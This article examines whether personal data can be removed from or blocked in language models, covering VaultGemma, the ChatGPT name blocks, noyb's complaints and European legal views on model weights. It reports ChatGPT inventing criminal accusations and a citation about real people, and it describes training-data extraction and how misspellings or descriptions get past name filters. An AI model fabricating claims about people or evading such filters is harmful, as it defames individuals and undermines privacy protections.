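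Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They detected no memorisation in this model but found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared. A test for 50-token passages can't rule out that the model would complete a short address, but the result is consistent with the guarantee.

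The protection made the model considerably less capable:

| Score (%) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Google trained VaultGemma with the older Gemma 2 recipe, which may explain part of its gap with Gemma 3. But the especially large drop on trivia makes sense, because a training method that keeps a model from learning an address that appears on one page will also make it worse at learning any other fact that rarely appears.

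VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 1B when it writes at length. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), it scored 39.5 per cent for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1 per cent for GPT-2. Such errors also harm privacy if they are about people. Google does not appear to have followed VaultGemma with a larger differentially private model, and today's leading chatbots are far more capable than any model it has shown it can train this way.

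Differential privacy would not fulfill Pruitt's request in any case. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that deletion requires an example to have no influence on the model, which would mean setting ε to 0, and that a model trained that way could not learn from anyone's data. Some researchers argue that people don't need deletion if their data's influence is small enough. That may satisfy someone who fears disclosure, but not someone who never agreed to have their data used for training.

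### Weights that other people already have

All of these methods change only the developer's own copy of the model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them before Pruitt's request still has a model that gives her address. The developer can release a corrected version, ask websites to take down the old one, and write terms that oblige users to switch, as BigCode did for The Stack, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

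Users also train downloaded weights further, compress them and publish the results under new names, and none of these models changes when the developer corrects the original. If a chatbot runs only on the operator's computers, Pruitt can still benefit from a request made years after training. With an open-weight model, the developer has to protect her before release, by masking her address in the training data or by limiting what the model can learn from any one page.

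## Blocking a chatbot's answers about a named person

A developer that can't erase Joan Pruitt's address from its model can still stop its own chatbot from giving the address to users. Search engines faced a similar problem earlier. Google controls which links appear in a search for her name, though not the newspaper that printed her address.

### Delisting by search engines

Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, wanted Google to remove search results linking to articles about the repossession of his home, according to BetaNews' *Google rejects most Right To Be Forgotten requests*. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on his case, known as Google Spain, and gave people a right to have certain links removed from search results for their names. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the links must be "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant,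 or excessive", and the search engine must also consider the public interest, including the person's role in public life.

This kind of removal, called delisting, applies to one link in searches for one name. If Pruitt lived in France and Google delisted the article about the planning dispute, people in France who searched for "Joan Pruitt" would no longer see it, but those who searched for "Mill Lane planning dispute" would. The article would stay on the newspaper's website, and Google would still show it in searches for her name outside Europe. Delisting is the opposite of a limit on reverse lookup, because it blocks the search that starts from the name and leaves other searches unaffected.

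Google's staff review each delisting request by hand. They delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions because it was old and of little public interest. They refused a Bulgarian politician's request to hide 11 pages about allegedly illegal professional conduct. Because they decide link by link, they can hide an article about Joan Pruitt and leave her daughter's web page in the results for the same name.

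By mid-February 2025, Google had received about 1.73 million requests to delist 6.8 million links, with some 178,000 of the requests arriving in the previous 12 months. It had delisted 51.3 per cent of the links it had reviewed. In the first year it rejected 58.7 per cent, and by early 2018 it had agreed to delist 43.4 per cent, according to Fortune (2018). These percentages are cumulative, so Google must have delisted well over half of the links it reviewed after 2018. Demand is still growing in some countries. Polskie Radio reports that requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to 24,200 in 2025, and that Google approves about half.

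Private individuals make most of the requests, but *Five years of the right to be forgotten* found that 1,000 heavy users, many of them law firms and reputation managers, had submitted 16 per cent of all the links in removal requests.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The same thing happened with the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to TechSpot, users who asked about these people saw messages such as "I'm unable to produce a response."

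At least two of them had complained about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually been a whistleblower. About a month later, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name, according to the site's article *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Hood and OpenAI settled out of court, according to *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024). Turley, an American law professor, had found that ChatGPT described a sexual harassment claim against him that nobody had made. In his account, quoted by 404 Media, ChatGPT also cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

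The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* cites a report that several people on the list had made erasure requests under the GDPR, and a theory that the Mayer block was meant for a Chechen member of Islamic State who had used the name as an alias. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, suggested in Deccan Herald that OpenAI might have wanted to avoid legal trouble over invented statements. OpenAI said it was working on a fix. ZME Science found that ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again within a day, but the other five names stayed blocked.

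Users' experiments suggest that OpenAI had put a simple filter around the model. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer", so the filter was probably matching an exact spelling. TechSpot reports that typing a blocked name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not work, which suggests the filter was checking the answer, since the name did not appear in the question. Willison notes that the blocks did not affect OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, so the weights could evidently still produce the names.

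This kind of filter can't tell people with the same name apart. ZME Science describes Brian Hood as a very common name. An electrician called Brian Hood would have got an error if he had asked ChatGPT to draft a letter with his name at the bottom.

The blocks also hid true information about the people who had complained. In Turley (2024), *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, the professor writes that for more than a year, anyone who tried to research him with ChatGPT got an error. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false accusation against him, but also from telling users about his work. He describes himself and the others as "effectively disappeared" and sees this as a sign of how much power AI companies have.

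### noyb's complaints

OpenAI's reply to another complainant helps explain why it blocked whole names. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy cases. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

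A filter for Schrems's birth date alone would be hard to build. ChatGPT samples its answers, so it might give a different wrong date each time, and it can write the same date as "3 May", "3/5" or "early May". OpenAI could block every date in any answer that mentions Schrems, but users would then lose the dates of his court cases too.

noyb took the complaint to Austria's data protection authority in April 2024. It also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about Schrems or where the data came from. The case moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because OpenAI has its main European office there. It was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

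The second complaint concerned a much more serious error about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer gave his real home town, the right number of sons, and nearly the right age gap between them, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply when he contacted the company.

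Removing Holmen from the training corpus would probably not have prevented the false accusation. No known web page contained it, and a model trained on data without his name can still generate a false story about him.

In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen. noyb also suggested a fine. It acknowledged that ChatGPT had since begun to search the web, which might make the same answer less likely. It argued that Norway could handle the case because OpenAI's American company ran the model, while its Dublin office mostly employed sales staff. But the DPC had taken over the case by the end of June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026.

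The DPC may first have to decide whether an invented statement about a person is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case by that test, because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact and attached them to his full name and real home town.

### Requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

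Schrems and Holmen both wrote to OpenAI before going to a regulator. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published procedures for people who object to a chatbot's answers about them.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the most detailed of the three, and its test resembles Google's for delisting. OpenAI considers whether the person has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, whether it comes from an official source, and what harm it might do. It gives more weight to privacy if the person was a child at the time. It doesn't investigate disputed facts, so the person has to supply evidence. Holmen could produce a clean criminal record, but an invented love affair would be much harder to disprove.

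The other two companies give less detail. Anthropic asks for evidence of the chatbot's answer and may refuse if the public has an interest in the information. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that people in some countries can object to the use of their data or ask for a correction.

| Chatbot | What the person provides | What the developer offers | What a successful request changes |
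|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The details, links to chats that show them, reasons, proof of identity | Case-by-case review | ChatGPT's answers |
| Claude | Name, e-mail address, and details of the answer, the prompt or the web pages it cited | A reply within one month under the GDPR, or three in complex cases | Answers, where Anthropic can correct them |
| Gemini | A Help Centre request, or a report made from the menu below an answer | A way to object or ask for a correction, where the law gives that right | Answers, for corrections; not specified for objections |

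None of the three offers to retrain a model or remove a person from its weights. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes corrections depend on "the technical capabilities of our models", and Anthropic promises a reasonable effort but warns that it may not always succeed. But OpenAI asks people whether they want it to remove a name, an e-mail address, a telephone number or a web address. This suggests that it can now block something narrower than a whole name, which it told Schrems it could not do.

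Deletion requests are harder to apply to the training text. Anthropic recognises a right to deletion, with exceptions, but warns that its ability to find a particular person's data in its training text is limited because it doesn't link that text to individuals. It may also use the same text to train later models. OpenAI (2025) says it masks personal details in its training text with its own tool, but it does this for everyone, whether or not they have asked.

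OpenAI's removal form covers only ChatGPT's answers. A chatbot that another company builds on OpenAI's API may still give a removed answer, much as the API could still produce the blocked names in 2024.

### How filters and refusals work

An exact-match filter is ordinary software that compares text with a list. To block answers that name Ruth Abney, the operator adds "ruth abney" to the list. After each new token, the software converts the answer so far to lower case and checks whether it contains anything on the list. If it does, the software stops the answer and shows an error.

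The operator can narrow the rule by requiring two matches. The filter might then block an exchange that contains both "ruth abney" and "555-0142", but allow answers about her work for the swimming club. It has to check the question as well as the answer, because a model asked for Ruth Abney's number can reply "555-0142" without repeating her name.

To create a learned refusal, the developer changes the model itself by fine-tuning it on questions paired with suitable replies. For example, "Where does Joan Pruitt live?" might be paired with "I can't help find a private person's address." The model then becomes more likely to give similar replies when users ask about other people, so the developer doesn't need a list of everyone. OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for some private details even when those details are publicly available.

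Desfontaines proposes that when people ask for erasure, the developer use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to make the model treat them the same way as people who do not appear in its training data. Unlike an error message, the answer would not reveal that Pruitt had made a request. But this helps only if the model reliably says that it doesn't know people it has never read about. ChatGPT instead invented a criminal record for Holmen, who was not a public figure.

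Chatbots that search the web also need a filter on the pages they find. The filter could remove the newspaper article about Pruitt before the model receives it. Desfontaines recommends adapting search engines' removal procedures for this filter.

Copying the delisting rule exactly would leave a gap, however, because the rule removes links only from searches for a name. A query about the Mill Lane dispute would still bring up the article, and the model could read Pruitt's address there. The filter therefore has to check the pages themselves for her name.

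Website owners can help, but they have to block the right crawler. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) explains that OpenAI uses one crawler to collect training text and another for ChatGPT's search. If the swimming club blocks only the training crawler, ChatGPT can still find Abney's number by searching.

### Where each method fails

The following comparison is based on how the methods work, since no published experiment appears to have tested all three on the same people.

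| Difficulty | Exact-match filter | Learned refusal | Filter on retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name | Misses it unless the answer uses the correct spelling | Usually still refuses | Works if the page has the correct spelling |
| Description without a name | Works only if the answer contains the name or another listed detail | May not recognise the person | Works if the page names the person |
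| Namesakes | Blocks all of them | Can use context, but may confuse them | Can remove one person's pages |
| Question of public interest | Blocks it if the rule covers the whole name | Can answer some questions and refuse others | Can keep some pages and remove others |
| Downloaded weights | Absent | Present, but users can train it away | Absent |

An operator can make an exact-match filter tolerate spelling mistakes, but the filter will then block more people. Changing, dropping or adding one letter in "Ruth Abney" gives roughly 500 spellings, including "Ruth Abbey", which could easily be somebody else's name. A filter that tolerated one wrong letter in "David Mayer" would also have blocked every David Meyer.

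Descriptions are harder to block because neither the question nor the answer has to contain a name. A user can ask for the telephone number of the club's treasurer and get only digits in reply. A filter for Abney's name would miss this, though a filter for her number would catch it. A model trained to refuse requests for private contact details might refuse this one, but such training is less dependable when users disguise the request. Wen and Li's privacy instructions likewise reduced identification but did not stop it.

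A mother and daughter, both named Joan Pruitt, live at the same address, and only the mother wants to hide it. If the operator blocks "Joan Pruitt" together with "27 Mill Lane", it hides the daughter's address without her consent. If it removes only pages about the mother, a stranger can get the address from the daughter's page. Better software can't resolve this conflict. The operator has to choose whose wishes to follow, and the daughter may never find out about the choice.

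Blocking a public figure's whole name can withhold information that voters may want, as when the block on Hood's name keeps ChatGPT from answering questions about his record as mayor. A learned refusal could hide his home address and still let the model discuss his decisions in office. Such a refusal is less suited to stopping one false claim about bribery, because the model would have to discuss the real case, in which he was the whistleblower, without repeating the error.

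Unlike the operator's filters, a learned refusal is part of the model's weights, so it comes with a downloaded model. However, users can weaken it with further training.

### Arguments for and against blocking

Blocking is much faster than retraining. OpenAI restored David Mayer's name within a day, and adding a name to a list doesn't have to take longer. A block is also easy to undo, so an operator can act on a plausible complaint before confirming every fact.

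A filter also blocks invented statements, so it is more useful to someone like Holmen than deleting training text. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't expose other people's data in the way that Borkar and colleagues found after retraining.

The main objection to blocking is that the data remain in the model. Someone who steals the weights, or an employee with direct access to them, can get the data without the filter. The operator also has to reapply every block in each new model and product, and keep a list of the people it hides, as data brokers do. Pruitt's address could reappear if an engineer forgets to connect the list to a new app. European regulators disagree about whether filters can satisfy the law.

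noyb also objects that hiding an error doesn't correct it. Desfontaines is wary of corrections, because people could abuse a power to influence what models say about them, and because a list of corrections would be difficult to maintain as the source pages change. He would offer erasure instead. That is reasonable for a private person like Holmen, who had no public reputation to maintain. It is less satisfactory for Hood, since silence about the bribery case also hides the fact that he helped to expose it.

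Turley's complaint points to the opposite danger, that companies will hide too much. Blocking a name is easy for a developer and may spare it a lawsuit, while users who lose the information may never know that it existed. Google publishes the number of delisting requests it receives, the share it grants and examples of its decisions. No chatbot developer appears to publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't judge how often developers grant politicians or company directors the kind of removal that Google refused the Bulgarian politician.

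## Whether model weights count as stored personal data in law

A filter can keep a chatbot from giving out Joan Pruitt's address while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Whether that satisfies European law depends partly on whether the weights contain her personal data. The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, with exceptions, and it regulates everything an organisation does with that data, including storing it.

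If the weights contain Pruitt's address, every company that keeps a copy of the model is storing her data and needs a legal basis under the GDPR, such as consent. She could also ask them to erase it from the model itself. If the weights contain no personal data, her rights cover only the training corpus, users' prompts and the chatbot's answers.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

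The data protection authority of the German city of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) concluded in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, uses the invented sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). Software splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's vocabulary contains these fragments but not the name, and it uses the same fragments to build other words. Training adds relations between tokens. For example, a model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe" ("effort").

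HmbBfDI compared these relations between tokens with items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those refers to a particular person or to something connected with one. The token "ller" doesn't refer to anyone, and the fact that it often follows "Mü" is information about German rather than about a woman called Mia Müller. The GDPR covers only information that "relates to" a person, so HmbBfDI concluded that weights fall outside it, regardless of how easily someone could be identified.

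The paper also describes a model's output as newly produced, because a model calculates its answer rather than returning a stored entry as a database does. The answer may match the training text by coincidence. HmbBfDI similarly rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a training corpus from a model the way the right key fully restores an encrypted file.

Finally, under the Court's case law, a person is identifiable only if someone could identify them by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. HmbBfDI thought extraction would usually fail this test, because it takes expertise and an attacker needs the training corpus to tell real details from invented ones. Nasr and colleagues had extracted training text from ChatGPT for about $200, but HmbBfDI replied that this paid only for the queries. The researchers also had to compare the results with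 nine terabytes of text. Deliberately getting round a developer's safeguards might also break German criminal law.

The choice between the two views has practical consequences:

| Situation | If weights hold no personal data | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| A company stores a downloaded model | The GDPR doesn't apply to the storage | The company needs a legal basis |
| A chatbot gives a false answer about someone | The person can demand a correction of the answer | The person may also have a claim concerning the model |
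| Someone asks for erasure | The request covers the corpus, prompts and answers | The request also covers the weights |
| The developer trained the model unlawfully | Other companies can still use it | Other companies have to check how the developer trained it |

HmbBfDI held that developers must comply with the GDPR when they train on personal data, and that operators must answer requests about prompts and outputs. It also told operators to install filters against extraction.

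The argument about tokens is weak by itself because it would apply equally to a text file, in which no single letter relates to Mia Müller but the letters in order do. HmbBfDI answers that a model keeps only general patterns of language. That is true of "ller" after "Mü", but it is less convincing for a model that gives 555-0142 after Ruth Abney's name 81 per cent of the time, since no pattern of English makes those digits follow that name. The argument about effort is also incomplete, because a stranger who gets a telephone number from a model can check it by ringing the number, without the training corpus.

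### The report that Hamburg changed its mind

In May 2025 a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The court refused. According to law professor Pesch's submission to a federal consultation, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) expressly gave up its 2024 view at the hearing.

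Pesch's report that HmbBfDI changed its mind may well be true, but it is second-hand. It relies on two independent sources that Pesch doesn't name, and HmbBfDI does not appear to have published a retraction. Pesch also cites a notice from the authority about Meta's training, but an objection to the training would not show a change of mind, because its 2024 paper already held that the GDPR applies to training.

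In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) cited its Danish counterpart in support of its position. The Danish authority had compared a model to a statistical report in 2023. A table of average incomes, for example, contains no personal data even though a statistician calculated it from individual tax returns.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle whether model weights count as stored personal data. The board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, which had no common position at the time. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the board rejected the claim that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that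 differs from the original text but still carries its information. Authorities therefore have to examine each model separately.

The board's test uses two probabilities. A model is anonymous only if both are "insignificant":

- the probability that someone extracts personal data about people in the training corpus directly from the model
- the probability that someone obtains such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not

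Under the EDPB's opinion, the authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, the time and the available technology. HmbBfDI also asked what effort was reasonable, so their disagreement is partly about facts. They also treat uncertainty differently. HmbBfDI treated the possibility that an output matches personal data by coincidence as a reason to doubt that the model stores the data. The EDPB's opinion requires the developer to provide evidence that the model is anonymous, and a developer that can't may breach its duty to show that it complies with the law.

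Both probabilities must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A model that reveals one private telephone number in every 100,000 fails the test, even though almost everyone in the corpus is safe.

Whether a model's weights count as personal data can also depend on how the developer releases the model. An authority may require less testing for a model that only a company's own employees can use than for one that anybody can download. Output filters make it less likely that queries will return personal data, but they may do nothing to stop someone from extracting it directly from the weights. Tests against known attacks provide evidence only about those attacks, so a model that seems anonymous this year may not be next year if someone finds a new attack.

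The EDPB says that a model designed to supply personal data from its training can never be anonymous. Examples include models that imitate a particular person's voice or answer questions about specific people. The EDPB doesn't say whether a general chatbot belongs to this group. Desfontaines argues that returning some personal data is part of what language models are for. If authorities accepted that argument, they would have little left to decide case by case about the best-known chatbots.

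Developers have a strong reason to want a finding of anonymity. Suppose a developer trained a model on Abney's page without a legal basis. The EDPB says that if the developer can show the finished model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If personal data remain in the model, another company that wants to use it must first carry out an appropriate check, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach.

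### Scholars who treat models as personal data

Nolte and colleagues argue, in direct reply to Hamburg and Denmark, that some models are themselves personal data. They say the format doesn't matter, since a photograph stored as a JPEG can be personal data even though nobody can read the file without software. They add that a language model, unlike a statistical report, can answer a question about a named individual. The answer doesn't have to be right, because partly wrong details can be enough to identify someone.

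They also edited a fact in GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights. Before the edit, the model completed the sentence "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterward, it answered "Macron". Its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, which suggests that the edit changed something fairly specific. But when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump".

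This experiment supports the claim that weights can carry a fact about a person. It also shows that erasure could be hard, because the edit changed one way of retrieving the fact but not another. But the fact concerned a president, who appears on many web pages, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-J holds anything about a little-known person such as a club treasurer.

If they are right, even uploading a model to a public website or downloading it from one counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer would also have to answer people's requests for access to their data. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the developer could run prepared prompts on the model or let the person making the request propose some. They warn that the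 model's answers may be incomplete or invented.

They anticipate the objection that such duties would be unmanageable, and reply that whether a law applies doesn't depend on how hard it is to obey. They prefer to adapt the remedies, and think some developers may be able to filter the model's answers instead of removing details from the weights. Their practical advice is therefore closer to Hamburg's than their legal theory is.

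Desfontaines would treat every language model trained on web-scale text as an "abstracted database" that contains personal data by default. In his view, a model processes those data whenever someone uses it, even if the answer mentions nobody, because the memorised details are part of the numbers that produce the answer. AI companies have replied that the details are too obscured to count as in use. He answers that if that were true, developers could remove the details from the training data without making the model worse, which research on memorisation contradicts. However, that research concerns memorisation in general, and a model could certainly do without one person's telephone number.

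His default has a practical advantage over the EDPB's test. Attacks on a model can show only the minimum it has memorised, so a dispute over anonymity may never end. A regulator that assumed the data were there could go straight to what the developer should do about them. Pesch reaches a similar conclusion about publicly available general models, noting that a chatbot user may extract training data by asking "Who is…?" But Pesch wants regulators to judge a company by what it does with a model. A messaging app that uses one only to transcribe voice messages is much less likely to reveal anybody's details than a public chatbot.

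### California's AB 1008

The California statute AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the definition of personal information in the state's general privacy law. Personal information can now exist in "abstract digital formats", and the examples include "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

This wording makes Hamburg's argument about tokens largely irrelevant in California, because the law's test is what a system can output, not how it stores information. The law also sets no minimum probability, so "capable" may be easier to satisfy than the EDPB's test. But because the law refers to systems, a developer might argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter is no longer capable of giving out Pruitt's address, even if the underlying model is. The EDPB's opinion leaves less room for that argument because it also covers direct access to the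 model.

Californians may gain less from the AB 1008 amendment than it seems to offer, because the same law excludes much publicly available information. In Europe, personal data stay protected after publication, as Nolte and colleagues point out. The amendment's definition may matter more from January 2027, when deletion rules will no longer exempt information that companies obtained from third parties.

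### Two copyright rulings

Courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether a model contains copies of its training material. Both cases were about copyright.

The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion, in London. English law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that the model was one because making it in the United Kingdom would have involved unlawful copying. On 4 November 2025 the High Court held that an infringing copy could be intangible but still had to be a copy. It found that the model was not one, because training on photographs had changed its weights but the finished weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

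GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction in the legal sense. The court held that this was so even though the models represented the lyrics only as probabilities, because a user could make them perceptible again. The judgment was not final at the time, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

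The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had outputs that matched particular lyrics, and it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. Getty's argument about imports did not rely on evidence that the weights held particular photographs. A court could accept both decisions by finding that a model contains only the works it can reproduce.

The Munich reasoning would help someone who claimed that a model contains her address, because the court rejected the idea that probabilities can't store anything. But it is only an analogy, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and a telephone number has no author in that sense. Data protection law protects information about a person in any wording. A model that has learnt Abney's number from several reworded pages might therefore hold her personal data without containing a copy of any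 page. The copy of the lyrics in a model that recites a song about the sea, on the other hand, may include no personal data.

The kind of evidence the Munich court relied on would also be harder to produce for most personal details. A model wouldn't reproduce several verses of a song by chance, but it can correctly guess a short telephone number or a common occupation.

### What a valid request requires

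The GDPR gives people only a conditional right to erasure. Many developers justify training on web pages by their "legitimate interests", which the law accepts if the training is necessary for those interests and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh them. The EDPB's opinion notes that people can object to such use. The developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. Pruitt's fear of a stalker would weigh heavily here, more than a company director's wish to hide a fraud conviction.

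Authorities and companies disagree about whether suppressing personal data in a model's output is enough to satisfy a successful request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, consulted on this in 2024. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that developers and trade groups mostly called retraining impractical and wanted to meet requests with output filters. Civil society groups said that users can get round filters and that developers should retrain any model that can't comply with the law.

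The ICO said filters "may not be sufficient" because they leave the data in the model. Developers need a way to carry out requests that concern the training corpus and, if the model contains personal data, the trained model too. The ICO complained that the industry had given it no clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures. Developers without effective tools might be processing data unlawfully, depending on their legal basis.

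This position is stricter than Hamburg's, but it is qualified by "may" and "if". The ICO did not decide which models contain personal data or name a method for removing it. Its consultation drew many arguments about unlearning, but most concerned theory rather than current use. The ICO was firmer about corrections. A developer's overriding interests can defeat a request for erasure, but not a request to correct data that a person can prove wrong. Someone in Max Schrems's position, who can prove his date of birth, would have a strong claim to correction.

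Pesch disagrees with developers who say they can't remove data from a model, and thinks removal is usually possible but expensive. However, Pesch accepts that a filter may be appropriate in some cases, because removing some people's data can make other people's easier to extract. This is a better argument for filters than cost, because it is based on the interests of the people whose data is involved.

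### The German consultation

Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, asked the public similar questions in July and August 2025. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) presented the results for the authority in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, based on 30 submissions. More than half of the submissions came from business, and the rest from researchers, civil society, public bodies and others.

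| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model be anonymous? | It depends on the risk (67%) | Never (17%), always (17%) |
| How great is the risk of extraction? | Real or high (37%) | Low (27%), reduced by safeguards (16%), varies (11%), extracted data aren't personal (9%) |
| How can developers meet people's requests? | At system level, through inputs and outputs (76%) | Nobody can establish who is affected (16%), change the law (4%), unlearning is usable (4%) |

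Even public bodies disagreed about whether language models are anonymous. One wrote that it never treated them as anonymous, because the conditions for anonymity were hardly realistic. Another called a model a mathematical abstraction that is always anonymous. Bortnikov and Gosten point out that the second view contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

Supporters of a risk-based test wanted it to consider how an organisation uses a model. One trade association argued that the risk could be minimal if only a small group inside a company had access to the model. This resembles the EDPB's distinction between internal and public models, though the EDPB requires evidence for both.

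The 76 per cent who favoured system-level measures did not necessarily think that they remove any data. The presentation describes filters and refusal training as treating the symptoms, and as the only currently practical approach. Retraining would delete the data, but respondents considered it too expensive.

The consultation collected the views of 30 interested parties, so it is better evidence of what companies are prepared to do than of what the law requires. The percentages also make the numbers look larger than they are. Bortnikov and Gosten don't state how many respondents answered the question about requests, but the four figures fit 25 answers exactly. If so, the 4 per cent who called unlearning usable were a single respondent.

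### Article 11 and the problem of finding the right person

Before a developer can erase Pruitt's data, it has to work out which data are hers. A search of the corpus for "Joan Pruitt" might find the article about the planning dispute, her daughter's web page and pages about several strangers with the same name. Article 11 of the GDPR covers organisations that hold personal data but don't need to know who the data are about. They don't have to collect more information just to answer requests. If they can show that they can't identify the person asking, most of that person's rights over the data don't apply unless she supplies the information needed to identify her.

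Trade bodies told the ICO that if a developer can't identify who the data in a model relate to, those data aren't personal. Article 11 doesn't go that far. It releases organisations from some duties concerning personal data, so it would have no purpose if data stopped being personal whenever an organisation couldn't identify the person. A neighbour who reads that Joan Pruitt lives at 27 Mill Lane also knows who she is, even if the developer doesn't.

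The ICO warned developers not to use Article 11 to avoid their obligations. They have to consider each request separately, explain why they can't identify the person who made it, and give that person an easy way to provide more details. The ICO also acknowledged that the article is meant to keep organisations from holding more data than they need. Without it, a developer might have to keep a file of names and birth dates in case somebody made a request.

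Extra details help the developer find a person's data in the corpus much more than in the weights. If Pruitt sends a link to the article, the developer can find every copy and leave them out of the next training run. But it can only check the weights by prompting the model. If the model answers that Joan Pruitt lives at 27 Mill Lane, that is true of both mother and daughter, and the developer can't tell whose page the model learned it from.

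Desfontaines proposes that developers use the same search of the corpus for access requests as for erasure requests. The developer would also send the person a copy of what it finds and warn them that the model may have memorised the data.

### What regulators did in 2026

Authorities spent much of 2026 on the stage before training, when developers can still delete data in the ordinary way. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft adopted in July, recommends that developers define what data they need before collecting it. They could avoid websites that typically contain certain kinds of data or clearly oppose scraping, and after collection they could filter the text by format and replace some real data with synthetic data. Under the draft, a developer may not have to notify everyone individually if that is impossible or would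 take disproportionate effort, so Abney might never learn that a developer had copied her club's page.

The Irish DPC supervises many of the large technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. It published its conclusions from that work in September 2026 as *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. The report describes a voluntary process in which companies show the regulator a product before launch and the regulator recommends changes. It has chapters on the legal basis for training, data minimisation and the right to object, but none on erasing data from a trained model.

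The DPC says that this approach has significantly improved how companies protect data, and that it intervenes urgently when they don't deal with the risks. Early advice can prevent problems that are hard to undo later, but it does less for people whose data are already in a model. The DPC has yet to decide noyb's two complaints about ChatGPT.

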